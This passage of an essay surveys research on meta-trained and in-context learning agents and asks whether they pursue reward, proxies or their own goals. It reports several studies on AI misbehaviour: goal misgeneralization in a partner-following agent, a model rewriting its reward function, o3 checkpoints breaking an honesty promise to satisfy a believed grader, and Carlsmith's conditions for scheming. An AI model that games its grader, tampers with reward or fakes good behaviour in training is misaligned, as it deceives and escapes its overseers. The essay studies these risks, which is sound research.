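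The evidence is limited because Goldie and colleagues trained each rule only once and tuned the settings of the language model's rules for each test environment. They did not test agents that learn in their activations, so the trade-off between the two approaches has to be judged from separate experiments. An explicit rule can keep improving an agent for millions of steps without running out of context, and a rule written as code is easy to read. But an explicit rule starts each task with little knowledge of similar tasks, which is why PPO needed 570 episodes in Dark Room while OmniRL needed 100.

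*ICR-RL* (2025) keeps the reinforcement learning algorithm in an ordinary program, which turns reinforcement learning into a series of prediction problems. The program gives these to TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data that was never trained on reinforcement learning and learns to make the predictions in context. According to the paper, OmniRL needs massive specialized training and handles only discrete tasks, while ICR-RL also handles continuous ones.

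### A continuum with a threshold in it

There is a good argument that recognition and learning differ only in degree. Ridge regression is Bayesian inference with a bell-shaped prior over all possible tasks, so it recognises a task among infinitely many. Q-learning makes an assumption about its tasks too, that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. On this view, which fits Demski's weather example, a general learner is a recogniser with a very broad prior. In Raventós and colleagues' standard training run, the transformer's behaviour shifted gradually from recognising its training tasks to ridge regression as the number of those tasks grew.

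The argument for a threshold is that more training had opposite effects below and above it. OmniRL's gain on new tasks also rose from 38.0% to 84.4% as the number of training tasks increased from 1,000 to 10,000, but there were no measurements in between, so the rise could be a steep slope rather than a threshold. The difference between recognising a task and learning one matters in practice, because a network that stores a list of tasks can become more confident and more wrong as it receives more evidence.

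The two views are compatible because the threshold separates networks that store individual tasks from networks that apply a method to a whole family of tasks, while the continuum describes how broad that family is. Most of the agents discussed here are past the threshold but work only within fairly narrow families.

| Agent | Hardest relevant test | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Larger mazes, new robot-arm tasks | Adapts within a family, transfers poorly to new kinds of task |
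| Prefrontal cortex model | New images, odds and arrangements of rewards | Adapts within a family whose rules never change |
| Adaptive Agent | New tasks from its own generator, hand-written tasks | Learns new combinations of familiar kinds of rule |
| Algorithm distillation | New goals, bandits with the good arms moved | As general as the method it copied in bandits, narrow in the dark rooms |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | New goals, shuffled actions | Slightly beyond its training tasks |
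| OmniRL | Tasks from outside its generator | Closest to a general learner, but only for small discrete tasks |
| Language model trained across attempts | Two games absent from that training | Unclear, because pretraining may have covered them |

Whether AdA recognises familiar tasks or learns new ones depends on what counts as a new task. It improved on most of its held-out tasks, which it cannot have memorised in training, but it failed at Spacer Tool, which required using familiar physics in a way that was almost never needed in training.

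## Following reward or having goals of their own

How widely an agent can learn is a separate matter from what it steers towards. AdA earned reward on tasks it had never met, but it could have done so without aiming at reward, or at anything. Three explanations fit that kind of success:

- A reward-follower steers towards the reward it observes, whatever produces it.
- A proxy-follower steers towards something that went with reward in training, as red went with doors in the maze example.
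- A responder reproduces responses that worked in training, such as repeating a choice that just paid. Nothing in the network represents an outcome to aim for.

### Telling the three apart

Suppose the two-armed machine from earlier, with two pulls, a known arm A that pays with probability 0.55 and an unknown arm B, drops a coin for each win. A display gives the agent its reward, 1 for a coin and 0 for none. The coins and the display always agree in training, but after training somebody inverts the display, so a coin gives 0 and no coin gives 1.

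A proxy-follower that goes by the coins is unaffected by the inversion and collects 1.108 coins on average. A reward-follower stays with B after a real loss and leaves it after a real win, and collects about 0.94 coins. A responder whose stored rules refer to the display makes the same choices as the reward-follower. The inversion therefore shows which signal an agent reads, but not whether it has a goal.

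Telling those two apart requires a change that the stored rules do not cover. Suppose A always paid 0.55 in training, and the agent now learns that A pays 0.70. An agent that plans from the odds pulls A twice and earns 1.40 on average. The responder still starts with B and earns 1.18 on average. If training had included many values for A, the responder could also have a rule for 0.70, and the test would then not distinguish the two.

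| Change | Reward-follower | Proxy-follower | Responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward input removed | Has nothing to steer by, and looks for the signal if it can | Carries on if it can still perceive the proxy | Does whatever it did in training when no reward came |
| Reward input inverted | Pursues outcomes that now read as high | Keeps to the proxy | Applies its rules with wins and losses swapped |
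| Reward input forged | Prefers a source of false high readings to real success, even one it has only inferred | Ignores false readings unless they mislead it about the proxy | Returns to a false source after a high reading, but does not plan to reach one |
| Stated goal changed, rewards unchanged | Goes back to the old behaviour once it sees that this still pays | Keeps to the proxy | Does what it did in training under that stated goal |

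### Tests on meta-trained agents

Researchers have made some of these changes, usually to answer another question. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, the network's performance on bandits fell to chance, as all three explanations predict. In the simulated dopamine experiment, the same group falsified the reward input, and the frozen network's choices shifted with it. That result fits a reward-follower or a responder, but it is little evidence about proxies because the network had no other information about the payouts. Chen and colleagues altered the rewards in recordings given to a decision-pretrained transformer, but they kept each arm's total the same, so the change did not make a different arm look better.

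Two results fit poorly with the idea that these agents only follow reward. AdA went left for several episodes when its stated goal was on the right, and RL² favored odd-numbered arms in Laskin and colleagues' shifted bandits.

The second result could also come from an agent that follows reward but is nearly certain that odd arms are rewarded. Such an agent would make the same choices as one whose goal is to choose odd arms. Training favoured odd arms so heavily that a Bayesian player would need a lot of contrary evidence to change its mind, so its strong prior could make it persist despite bad results. A test therefore counts against reward-following only if it supplies enough evidence to overcome any reasonable prior.

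### The agent that followed its partner

The most detailed case is a DeepMind agent described in *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2022). The agent has a recurrent memory and observes its own reward, a set-up taken from RL². It has to visit coloured spheres in a 3D world in a hidden cyclic order. The first sphere always earns a reward of 1. After that, the right next sphere earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. After a mistake, the sequence restarts from the sphere the agent has just entered. The reverse of the correct order also counts as correct, so five spheres have 12 possible orders and a blind guess has one chance in 12.

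A partner bot that had access to the order appeared and disappeared at random during training. The agent learned to follow the bot and to repeat the route from memory after it had gone. The reward never depended on following, although an additional loss trained the agent's memory to track the partner's position.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, then paired the trained agent with an "anti-expert" that always moved to a wrong sphere. (The first author is the Rohin Shah of the 2020 dispute.) Across 100 random worlds with five spheres, the agent followed the anti-expert despite repeated penalties and scored far below a random policy. An agent that stood still or wandered would usually have scored 0 or 1.

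The penalties in the agent's input contained enough information to solve the task. Under the rules above, a penalty for going from one sphere to another means the two are not neighbours in the correct order. One penalty cuts the 12 possible orders to six. If the partner keeps moving to spheres it has not yet visited, a second penalty leaves two orders and a third leaves one. An agent that reasoned from its rewards could have worked out the whole route after four spheres and stopped following the partner.

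Bhoopchand and colleagues plotted single episodes that show the pattern more clearly. In one, the bot took the correct route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent followed it, though it had just collected reward on the correct route. In another, the bot showed a wrong route and disappeared, and the agent kept repeating that route alone. The researchers also found a unit in the agent's memory that became active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, regardless of the reward it got there.

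This agent was not a reward-follower, but it is harder to decide whether it was a proxy-follower or a responder. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour. What the system does fits some goal other than the intended one, even though it could quickly be tuned to do the intended task. Their definition does not require the system to represent that other goal, but it does exclude plain breakdowns. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which they class as a failure of capability.

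A strong prior could also explain some of this. The partner was always right in training, so an agent might treat its own penalties as less reliable than the partner. One plotted episode is limited evidence against this explanation, because the agent abandoned a route that had been earning reward even though the correct order never changes within an episode.

The cause appears to be the training partners, and Bhoopchand and colleagues call the result unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts. They suggest training with noisy partners and partners that have other aims. One of their variants shows that this kind of network can learn to use its reward. They trained it only in a small flat world with four spheres and never raised the difficulty. The agent first explored, then learned to follow the bot, then to remember, and finally stopped needing the bot. It tried out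 different orders of visiting the spheres by itself, then ran the correct one more efficiently than the bot did. When the training worlds kept getting harder, the agent never reached this last phase.

Variety in training has fixed a similar fault in an ordinary agent. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is normally at the end of the level, and agents learn to run there whether or not a coin is present. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, the agent's score hardly changed. After training with the coin at varying positions in the last fifth of the level, the agent found coins placed anywhere in the level.

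### Turner's argument, and agents that can see their reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that agents might not become reward-followers. He called an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, whether or not it represents reward internally. He wrote that many people assume reinforcement learning produces such agents more or less by definition.

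His argument starts from the role of reward in training, as a number the algorithm uses to strengthen the computations that came before it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot's network was working out where the trash was and how to pick it up, so training strengthens those computations. It can strengthen computations about the button only if the network already has some. Later the robot may learn what the button does, and could then predict that pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and leave the trash on the floor. If the robot steers towards a clean room, that prediction gives it a reason not to press the button.

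One objection is that training selects for high reward and so for agents that pursue it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, and that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that optimize for it. Another objection relies on theorems that some algorithms converge on the reward-maximizing policy. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything, but a real agent would not survive doing so. A note added in September 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which include PPO and the outer training of RL².

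Unlike the robot's network, which never receives the reward, RL² receives it at every step and needs it to play bandits. The outer training therefore has to strengthen computations that respond to reward, so Turner's reason for expecting few such computations early in training does not apply to RL².

These agents are not necessarily reward optimizers. A network may use reward as evidence about the task without seeking high reward for its own sake. Nobody could tell the difference on a bandit, because reward is the only sign of success. The sphere-visiting agent could observe its reward but followed its partner instead. Whether an agent relies on reward seems to depend on whether its training tasks offered an easier cue. Bandits offer none, while AdA has its stated goal and the sphere-visiting agent had its partner.

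The robot's reason to avoid the button is also weaker for a frozen network. Pressing it would no longer change the robot's goals and would only fill its memory with false readings until the lifetime ended. A proxy-follower might still avoid that, since the false readings would spoil its evidence about the task. *Two notions of a goal*, a forum essay that discusses Turner's claim, contrasts agents that have a training cut-off with continual learners such as people. After the cut-off, the first kind only optimize their actions, while continual learners also keep acquiring new motivations from feedback. An in-context learner falls between the two, because its weights have stopped changing but feedback still alters what it does.

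### Which period the goal covers

A reward-follower could care about reward over a short time or a long one. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems would fake good behaviour in training, defines an episode as the period that training directly pressures a model to optimize. Carlsmith uses "reward-on-the-episode seeker" for a model that pursues reward within that period and cares about nothing after it. He distinguishes this from a model that wants to maximize reward over all time, and thinks people move too quickly from one idea to the other.

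For RL², the episode in Carlsmith's sense is the whole lifetime, so giving up reward in one run through a maze to do better in the next is trained behaviour. If Jiang and colleagues' language model gave up early wins at Minesweeper to learn more, that was trained behaviour too. An observer who took a single game as the episode could mistake this for a goal that reaches beyond the model's training.

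An agent with a goal that reached beyond its lifetime would give up reward that counted within that lifetime in order to change something that lasts after the reset. It could do this if it can save files for later runs to read, but not in a bandit task, where nothing carries over. The designer also doesn't always choose the period over which reward counts, as in the unbroken streams of data that Ortega and colleagues describe.

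Carlsmith also explains why hard training need not remove a proxy. He imagines a model that was trained to collect gold coins but learned to collect gold things in general. If every gold thing in training is a coin, this model earns the maximum reward, so more pressure towards high reward doesn't change it. To remove the proxy, the trainer has to include a gold thing that earns nothing, such as a gold cupcake. Following the partner was a proxy of this sort, and a misleading partner in training would have played the same role as the cupcake.

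### Steered optimizers

Mesa-optimization assumes that an outer process finds the inner algorithm by search. Byrnes (2020), in *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”*, asked AI safety researchers to also consider an arrangement in which people write the inner algorithm, which then learns about the world, plans and acts in one very long run. An outer layer monitors the inner algorithm and steers it with reward or other signals. The inner algorithm models what tends to accompany those signals and adopts that as a goal. Byrnes thinks the human brain works roughly like this, with older structures beneath the cortex steering the neocortex.

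| | Search over algorithms | Steered optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Outer layer | Runs the inner algorithm, scores it and adjusts it by gradient descent | Sends signals while the inner algorithm runs |
| Inner layer | Whatever the search finds | Written by people, then fills with learned content |
| Number of training runs | Millions, by Byrnes's guess | Perhaps one, or a few dozen for debugging |
| Where its goal comes from | It may have none, and by default nobody knows what it is | It forms goals from the signals, but by default nobody knows which ones it has at any given time |

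Both can end up with goals that differ from the ones the outer layer rewards, but in the steered case the agent may anticipate the steering. Byrnes gives the example of a person who refuses to try a drug for fear of becoming addicted. The reward would give the person a new goal that their present goals oppose, so they avoid it. An agent could instead want whatever the signals reward, which Byrnes compares to hedonism. Its goals would match its steering, but it would have a strong reason to tamper with the signals.

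RL² has features of both cases. Gradient descent found its inner learner, as in the search scenario, but the finished agent also receives rewards that redirect it as it runs. Byrnes allows for such mixtures and gives the example of the brain, which evolution designed and which then steers itself. RL² lacks the foresight in the drug example. An agent would have to model its own learning to avoid a reward because of how that reward would change its later choices. The experiments on bandits, mazes and spheres did not test for such avoidance, and the tasks gave the agents no reason for it.

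### Whether trained models come to seek reward

Turner had in mind agents that start learning from scratch. In 2025 he added that he had not understood how pretraining changes the picture. A language model already has a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so the training could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He has since said that reward-seeking now seems more likely to him than it did in 2022, partly because models are trained on so much text about AI systems that seek reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unprompted.

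He also separates two things that people call reward hacking. Hard-coding the answers to a test is an unintended solution to the task, while rewriting the function that computes the reward targets the reward itself. He argues that nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind. His main evidence is an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. McKee-Reid and colleagues' models exploited their scores far more often, but mostly through unintended solutions. He does not think that models writing about wanting a high reward settles whether they aim at reward itself, since they may use the word loosely to mean doing well.

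Gwern Branwen disagrees. He holds that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum post that asks for proofs or experiments on the question.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, supplied an experiment. The team, from the safety research organization Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They changed those beliefs in this way:

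1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are swapped.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

After reading the first set, a model that followed its developers would break the promise less often, while one that followed the grader would break it more often. The researchers used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

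| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did with documents saying that the grader rewards completion. Documents with an honest grader changed its behavior more, making it keep its promise even though they also said that leadership preferred completion. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks would not have done that. On 14 coding tests, where the documents described style preferences, the grader's influence also tended to grow during training, while the influence of other parties changed little. The average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in a separate model trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 in the original.

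This is a version of the test that changes the stated goal. The researchers used fine-tuning because some models recognized a test when they put the grader's preference in the prompt. GPT-5.5 took the contrast between grader and user as a sign that it was being tested and wrote the code the way the user liked it. The small agents aren't aware of being tested, so inverting their reward input is still a fair test.

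The result is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its beliefs about grading. This is closer to following reward than learning an unintended shortcut would be, because the models' choices depended on what they believed the grader wanted. It does not meet Turner's standard, since the models chose among ways of doing a task and did not try to alter the signal itself. The models had also not had safety training, and the trend varied between tests. The documents also differ somewhat from a reward input, because they changed the model's weights before the test, while an in-context learner receives rewards as it plays.

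### What scheming would need

Hubinger and colleagues' worst case is a model that behaves well in training to protect a different goal. Carlsmith calls such models schemers and lists three things they need:

- situational awareness, meaning that the model understands that it is in training and what the training rewards
- goals that extend beyond the episode
- a strategy of earning reward during the episode because this will give the model, or other AI systems, more power later

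The agents trained from scratch on bandits, mazes and game worlds have shown none of the three. AdA's inputs include how much time is left but nothing about the process that set its weights. Its lifetimes end in a reset, and its training gave it no incentive to pursue anything beyond them. The sphere-visiting agent had something like an unintended goal, which Carlsmith explicitly distinguishes from scheming. A schemer in its place would have understood that the penalties counted against it and would have gone for the reward. The agent instead followed its partner into penalties openly, so the researchers could find the fault by swapping the partner.

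Language models come closer to meeting the first requirement. Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints from the o3 training reasoned about graders in roughly 30% of transcripts on tests designed to elicit such reasoning. The promise experiment can't show whether models meet the other two requirements, because its measure gives the same result for a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and a model that wants approval to avoid being changed. The two should behave differently where no grader remains, or where the grader can no longer affect anything the model cares about. The first would have lost its goal, and the second would be free to pursue whatever goal it had been protecting.

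## How strong the inner learner is compared with its training

An unintended goal is more worrying in an agent that can learn a lot after its training ends. The agents built so far learn little within a lifetime compared with what they learned in training. They are limited by the information in each reward, the size of their memory, the computation they can do per step, and the expectations they bring from training.

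### What a reward can reveal

A yes-or-no reward has two possible values, so k of them can arrive in at most 2ᵏ different sequences. An agent that has to single out one of N equally likely tasks from such rewards alone therefore needs at least

log₂ N

of them. AdA's training pool held 25 billion tasks, so the minimum is 35 rewards. For the 10⁴⁰ tasks that its generator can produce, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, it is 133. Thirteen episodes with one yes-or-no result each could distinguish at most 8,192 tasks.

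Real rewards usually carry less than one bit, because one outcome is more likely than the other. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten, each result carries about 0.47 bits, so identifying one task among 25 billion would take at least 74 results. Randomness in the rewards lowers the information per result further. On a two-armed bandit where one arm pays with probability 0.8 and the other with 0.4, the first pull carries only about an eighth of a bit about which arm is better.

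The agent may also be unable to ask the most useful question. Suppose a hidden rule requires one particular pair out of six objects. There are 15 pairs, so four well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to identify the right one, but an agent that can test only one pair at a time needs eight attempts on average.

AdA gets far more than one bit of information per episode. Its camera image contains 20,736 numbers at every step, and if two objects vanish when they touch, AdA can see that it has hit a dead end even though its reward is still zero. About 16 of the 35 bits are needed to identify which of the 50,000 worlds it is in, and AdA can see the world. The other 19 are needed to identify which of the 500,000 games it is playing, and its inputs partly describe the game before it moves. It also doesn't have to identify the exact task, since one plan may work for many tasks. The estimate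 matters most when reward is the only evidence, as in a bandit.

The estimate also does not cover planning. A chess program has all the rules but still needs computation to choose among a huge number of moves.

### Memory and computation

The first RL² agents had to fit everything they learned about a task into 256 numbers. AdA can hold about 2.8 million numbers in memory for its current task (1,536 for each stored step in each layer), less than 1% as many as the 353 million weights it learned in training.

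More memory requires more computation. In a smaller version of AdA, extending the memory from 600 steps to 4,200 made each decision take six times as much computation. In another design, a small recurrent network summarizes recent events and the transformer stores only some of the steps. This let the agent look back four times as far without extra computation.

AdA uses about 17.6 billion arithmetic operations for every decision, whether easy or hard. A language model can vary the amount of computation by writing out more or less reasoning before it answers.

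Expectations learned in training can lead an agent to waste the little information it gets. For example, AdA kept going left despite getting no reward, and RL² stuck to odd-numbered arms.

### Five weeks of training for nine minutes of play

The next table compares AdA's training with a lifetime of 13 episodes. Each operation count is the paper's per-step figure multiplied by the number of steps.

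| | Outer training | One lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 125 billion, including 25 billion for the teacher | At most 3,900 |
| Time at AdA's playing speed | About 530 years | Under 9 minutes |
| Arithmetic operations | About 2 × 10²¹, without the teacher | About 7 × 10¹³ |

By either count, training was about 30 million times larger. It took around five weeks, and Nikulin and colleagues point out that agents of this type adapt faster only if they get much more training beforehand.

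The ratio exaggerates how little AdA learns in a lifetime, because the training also had to teach it to see, move and pick things up. The agent also uses that training in every task it plays afterwards. If a conventional algorithm needed 10 million steps per task, it would take as many steps to learn 12,500 tasks as AdA's training took.

AdA stopped improving after 13 episodes unless its training included longer lifetimes. Longer training lifetimes helped even without more memory, which suggests that the agent had also learned better ways to explore.

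Later agents have kept learning for longer, but on simpler problems. OmniRL improved for about 36,000 steps, and Ma and colleagues' compressed memory helped an agent continue after long interruptions, while ORBIT's context still had room for only three attempts at a game. Longer contexts have therefore delayed the point where learning levels off, but none of these agents has been shown to improve indefinitely.

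### Fast because it is specialized

In 2020 Demski asked why training would build a second learning algorithm inside a network when the first one already worked. Gwern Branwen replied that the inner algorithm can be much faster because it only has to work on tasks like those in its training, while the outer one has to work on almost anything. Similarly, a program that only plays tic-tac-toe needs far less computation than AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to cope with any computable environment.

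Branwen's example was Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand. The general-purpose algorithm PPO trained a recurrent network to adapt to many versions of the hand. Branwen guessed that this network adjusts to a new hand several orders of magnitude faster than PPO could train a network for that hand. But the network would be no use for the video game Dota 2, where PPO still works.

Rabinowitz makes the same division in *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019), which compares ordinary deep learning with trained recurrent networks. The trained networks need far less data than ordinary deep learning, but they are less general because they are limited to their domain.

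Specialization explains the inner learner's speed, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on the range of tasks such a learner can handle. A network could specialize in a very wide family of tasks if its training covered one. OmniRL is a step in that direction, but its wider range made it learn more slowly than a version trained on only 100 tasks.

Branwen's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adds that a fast inner learner may be learning the wrong thing. He describes agents trained to play capture-the-flag in Quake. Each agent learned quickly from the points it earned during a match, while a slower process selected agents by whether their team won. An agent could score well by collecting points at its team's expense, but the slower selection would eventually remove it. Branwen expects that without this selection, such a system would risk settling on selfish or short-sighted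 play.

Once developers freeze a network, the slow process of training no longer corrects it. For the agents described so far, the damage from uncorrected errors is limited because each lifetime is short and the reset erases whatever the agent has learned. Agents that run for weeks and save files may not have these safeguards.

### What the inner learner can do that weight updates cannot

Demski suggested two answers to his own question. The outer algorithm might get rewards too rarely, so that an inner learner with faster feedback of its own would help. Or the outer algorithm's learning rate might be too slow or inflexible.

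Evan Hubinger proposed a third answer, that the outer algorithm learns only after the agent has acted, but the network can learn while it is deciding what to do. If playing well requires learning during a lifetime, the network has to do that learning itself.

Vlad Mikulik, a co-author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, objected that this is not true of reinforcement learning in general, because a programmer can update the weights after every step. He suspected that a recurrent network trained that way on many bandits would still learn to learn.

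Hubinger replied that even such an algorithm cannot learn from an action before the agent has taken it. If every efficient way of choosing well requires some computation, the network has to do that computation itself before it acts, because gradient descent will not do it at each step and store the answer in the weights.

Mikulik accepted this but thought it proved less than Hubinger wanted. Anything the network carries from one step to the next could, in principle, have gone into the weights between those steps. Hubinger's argument therefore applies only to what happens within a single step, which Mikulik would not call learning because he takes the word to imply a lasting change.

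Hubinger then offered language modelling as an example. To predict the next words, a model has to work out from the prompt what the writer is trying to do. Mikulik agreed that this is learning in the everyday sense, especially if a future model could prove new theorems from definitions it had just read. But he didn't think it showed that a model needs a reinforcement learning algorithm inside it.

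His own explanation was that gradient updates are a clumsy way to track what happens within a lifetime. A network without memory could record a bandit's results only in its weights, which small gradient steps may not be able to move to the right values, whereas a network with memory can change its activations in whatever way suits the task.

The Bayesian player from the two-armed machine shows the difficulty. With a uniform prior, the first result should move its estimate of an arm a third of the way towards that result, and the hundredth should move it about a hundredth of the way. An update with a fixed step size cannot do both. Mikulik proposed testing his idea with MAML, which trains a network's weights to be easy to adjust. He expected ordinary gradient steps to track the record of results well after training on bandits.

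Mikulik's account seems to fit bandits better, because slow weight updates could have done the same job, though badly. Hubinger's account matters more for models that do a lot of computation before each action. It explains why training would favor planning within a single decision, when a weight update would come too late to help.

### Human learning and evolution

Evolution is the usual example of a training process that produced a stronger learner than itself. It selects for reproduction, which gives very little feedback in each generation, yet the brains it produced learn for decades. Evolution plays no part in what a person decides. People pass on their knowledge in writing, and they use contraception, which prevents the reproduction that evolution selected for.

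The same might happen to a network. Suppose training on short lifetimes produced a general method for building up knowledge, together with a goal that matched reward only in familiar situations. In a much longer lifetime, the network could reach plans and situations that never came up in training, where gradient descent had no chance to correct its behaviour. Good behaviour in training would be weak evidence of good behaviour in a longer lifetime, because the training lifetimes were too short for the problem to appear. The inner learner would not have to be better than gradient descent at everything. It would need only enough time and room to keep learning.

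Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely to arise this way. He takes the analogy to require that:

- an outer search process finds an inner algorithm
- the search does most of the design work, so that people don't understand the result
- the inner algorithm is generally intelligent by itself, without the outer process running

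He expects two of these to hold but not all three. He prefers to compare the genome to the program that engineers write, and a person's lifetime to training. Engineers would design the learning algorithm themselves, as they have designed every well-known one so far. Automated search is best at finding algorithms that are complicated but need little computation, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles and need a huge amount of computation.

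Byrnes also thinks that imitating evolution directly would take too long. A learner that started from nothing might need weeks or years to understand the world, so the outer search would get very few results to learn from. AdA's 100 billion training steps covered at least 55 million lifetimes, but they would have covered only about 420 if each lifetime had been a year of play.

A search could avoid this by producing a network that already knows a lot and can keep learning without changes to its weights. Byrnes considers this the most likely way for the analogy to succeed, and he grants that GPT-3 had part of what this requires. But he argues that the more a network knows at the start, the less it gains in training from being able to learn. Developers would also have to solve the problem of open-ended learning twice, once in the training algorithm and once in the network's activations. He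 expects them instead to keep updating the weights while the system is in use.

His last argument is that to sort a list, a network has to build the sorting procedure out of matrix multiplications, which takes far longer than running an ordinary program on the same chip.

Some of this looks weaker after the experiments on meta-training. Byrnes believed that such work mostly adjusts a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote, though he allowed that there might be exceptions. RL² is one, because nobody wrote the procedure it uses to explore a bandit. His first obstacle also has a partial answer, because prior knowledge cannot replace finding out facts that are random in each lifetime, like the positions of the mines in Minesweeper. Training on such games made Jiang and colleagues' language model better at learning from its failures, even though it already knew a lot. Finally, an agent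 that can write and run code can sort a list with an ordinary program.

Byrnes's comparison still fits the current evidence better than the evolutionary one. He puts the human genome at less than a gigabyte and the neocortex at over 100 trillion synapses, so nearly all of a person's knowledge is learned during their lifetime, though he warns that synapse count doesn't measure stored information. AdA has the reverse proportions, with more than 100 numbers learned in training for each one it can store about its current task.

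### Longer contexts and notes

Byrnes gave GPT-3's limited context window as one reason it could not expand its knowledge indefinitely. Context windows have grown since, and an agent that writes notes, as Jiang and colleagues' model does with its reflections, does not have to keep its whole history in context. If the agent saves the notes to files, a later run can continue from them, so the lifetime no longer ends when the context is full.

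Notes help an agent remember and let it spread a long calculation over many steps. They do not add information to a reward, and the same frozen weights determine what the agent writes down and how it interprets its notes. A mistaken habit from training could therefore spoil the notes. A system that improves through its notes would come close to the case that Byrnes thought could vindicate the analogy. If its developers also keep training it on its own experience, it becomes the kind of system he expected.

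### Measuring the gap

The most direct test is to give two copies of one model the same experience on an unfamiliar task. One copy reads the history with its weights frozen, while the other updates its weights on it. The frozen copy should lead at first, and the amount of experience the updated copy needs to overtake it measures how far learning in activations can go. If that amount grows steadily in newer models, the inner learner is closing the gap with training. If the updated copy never overtakes the frozen one, even on long tasks unlike those in training, the inner learner has caught up.

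The existing results are only rough versions of this test. On the pendulum task, OmniRL learned faster than PPO but levelled off at a lower score. AdA was compared with a copy of itself whose weights were updated, but that copy had practised on the test tasks. The tasks also have to reward memory, so Nikulin and colleagues limited the number of steps per episode to prevent an agent from succeeding by trying everything again each time.

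A second test would address the worry about goals more directly. Researchers could train several networks on different families of tasks, so that they start with different habits, then give them all the same long experience. If the networks still behave differently at the end, their training still governs their behavior. If they come to behave alike, what they learned in their lifetimes has replaced the habits from training, and tests run right after training would no longer predict their behavior.
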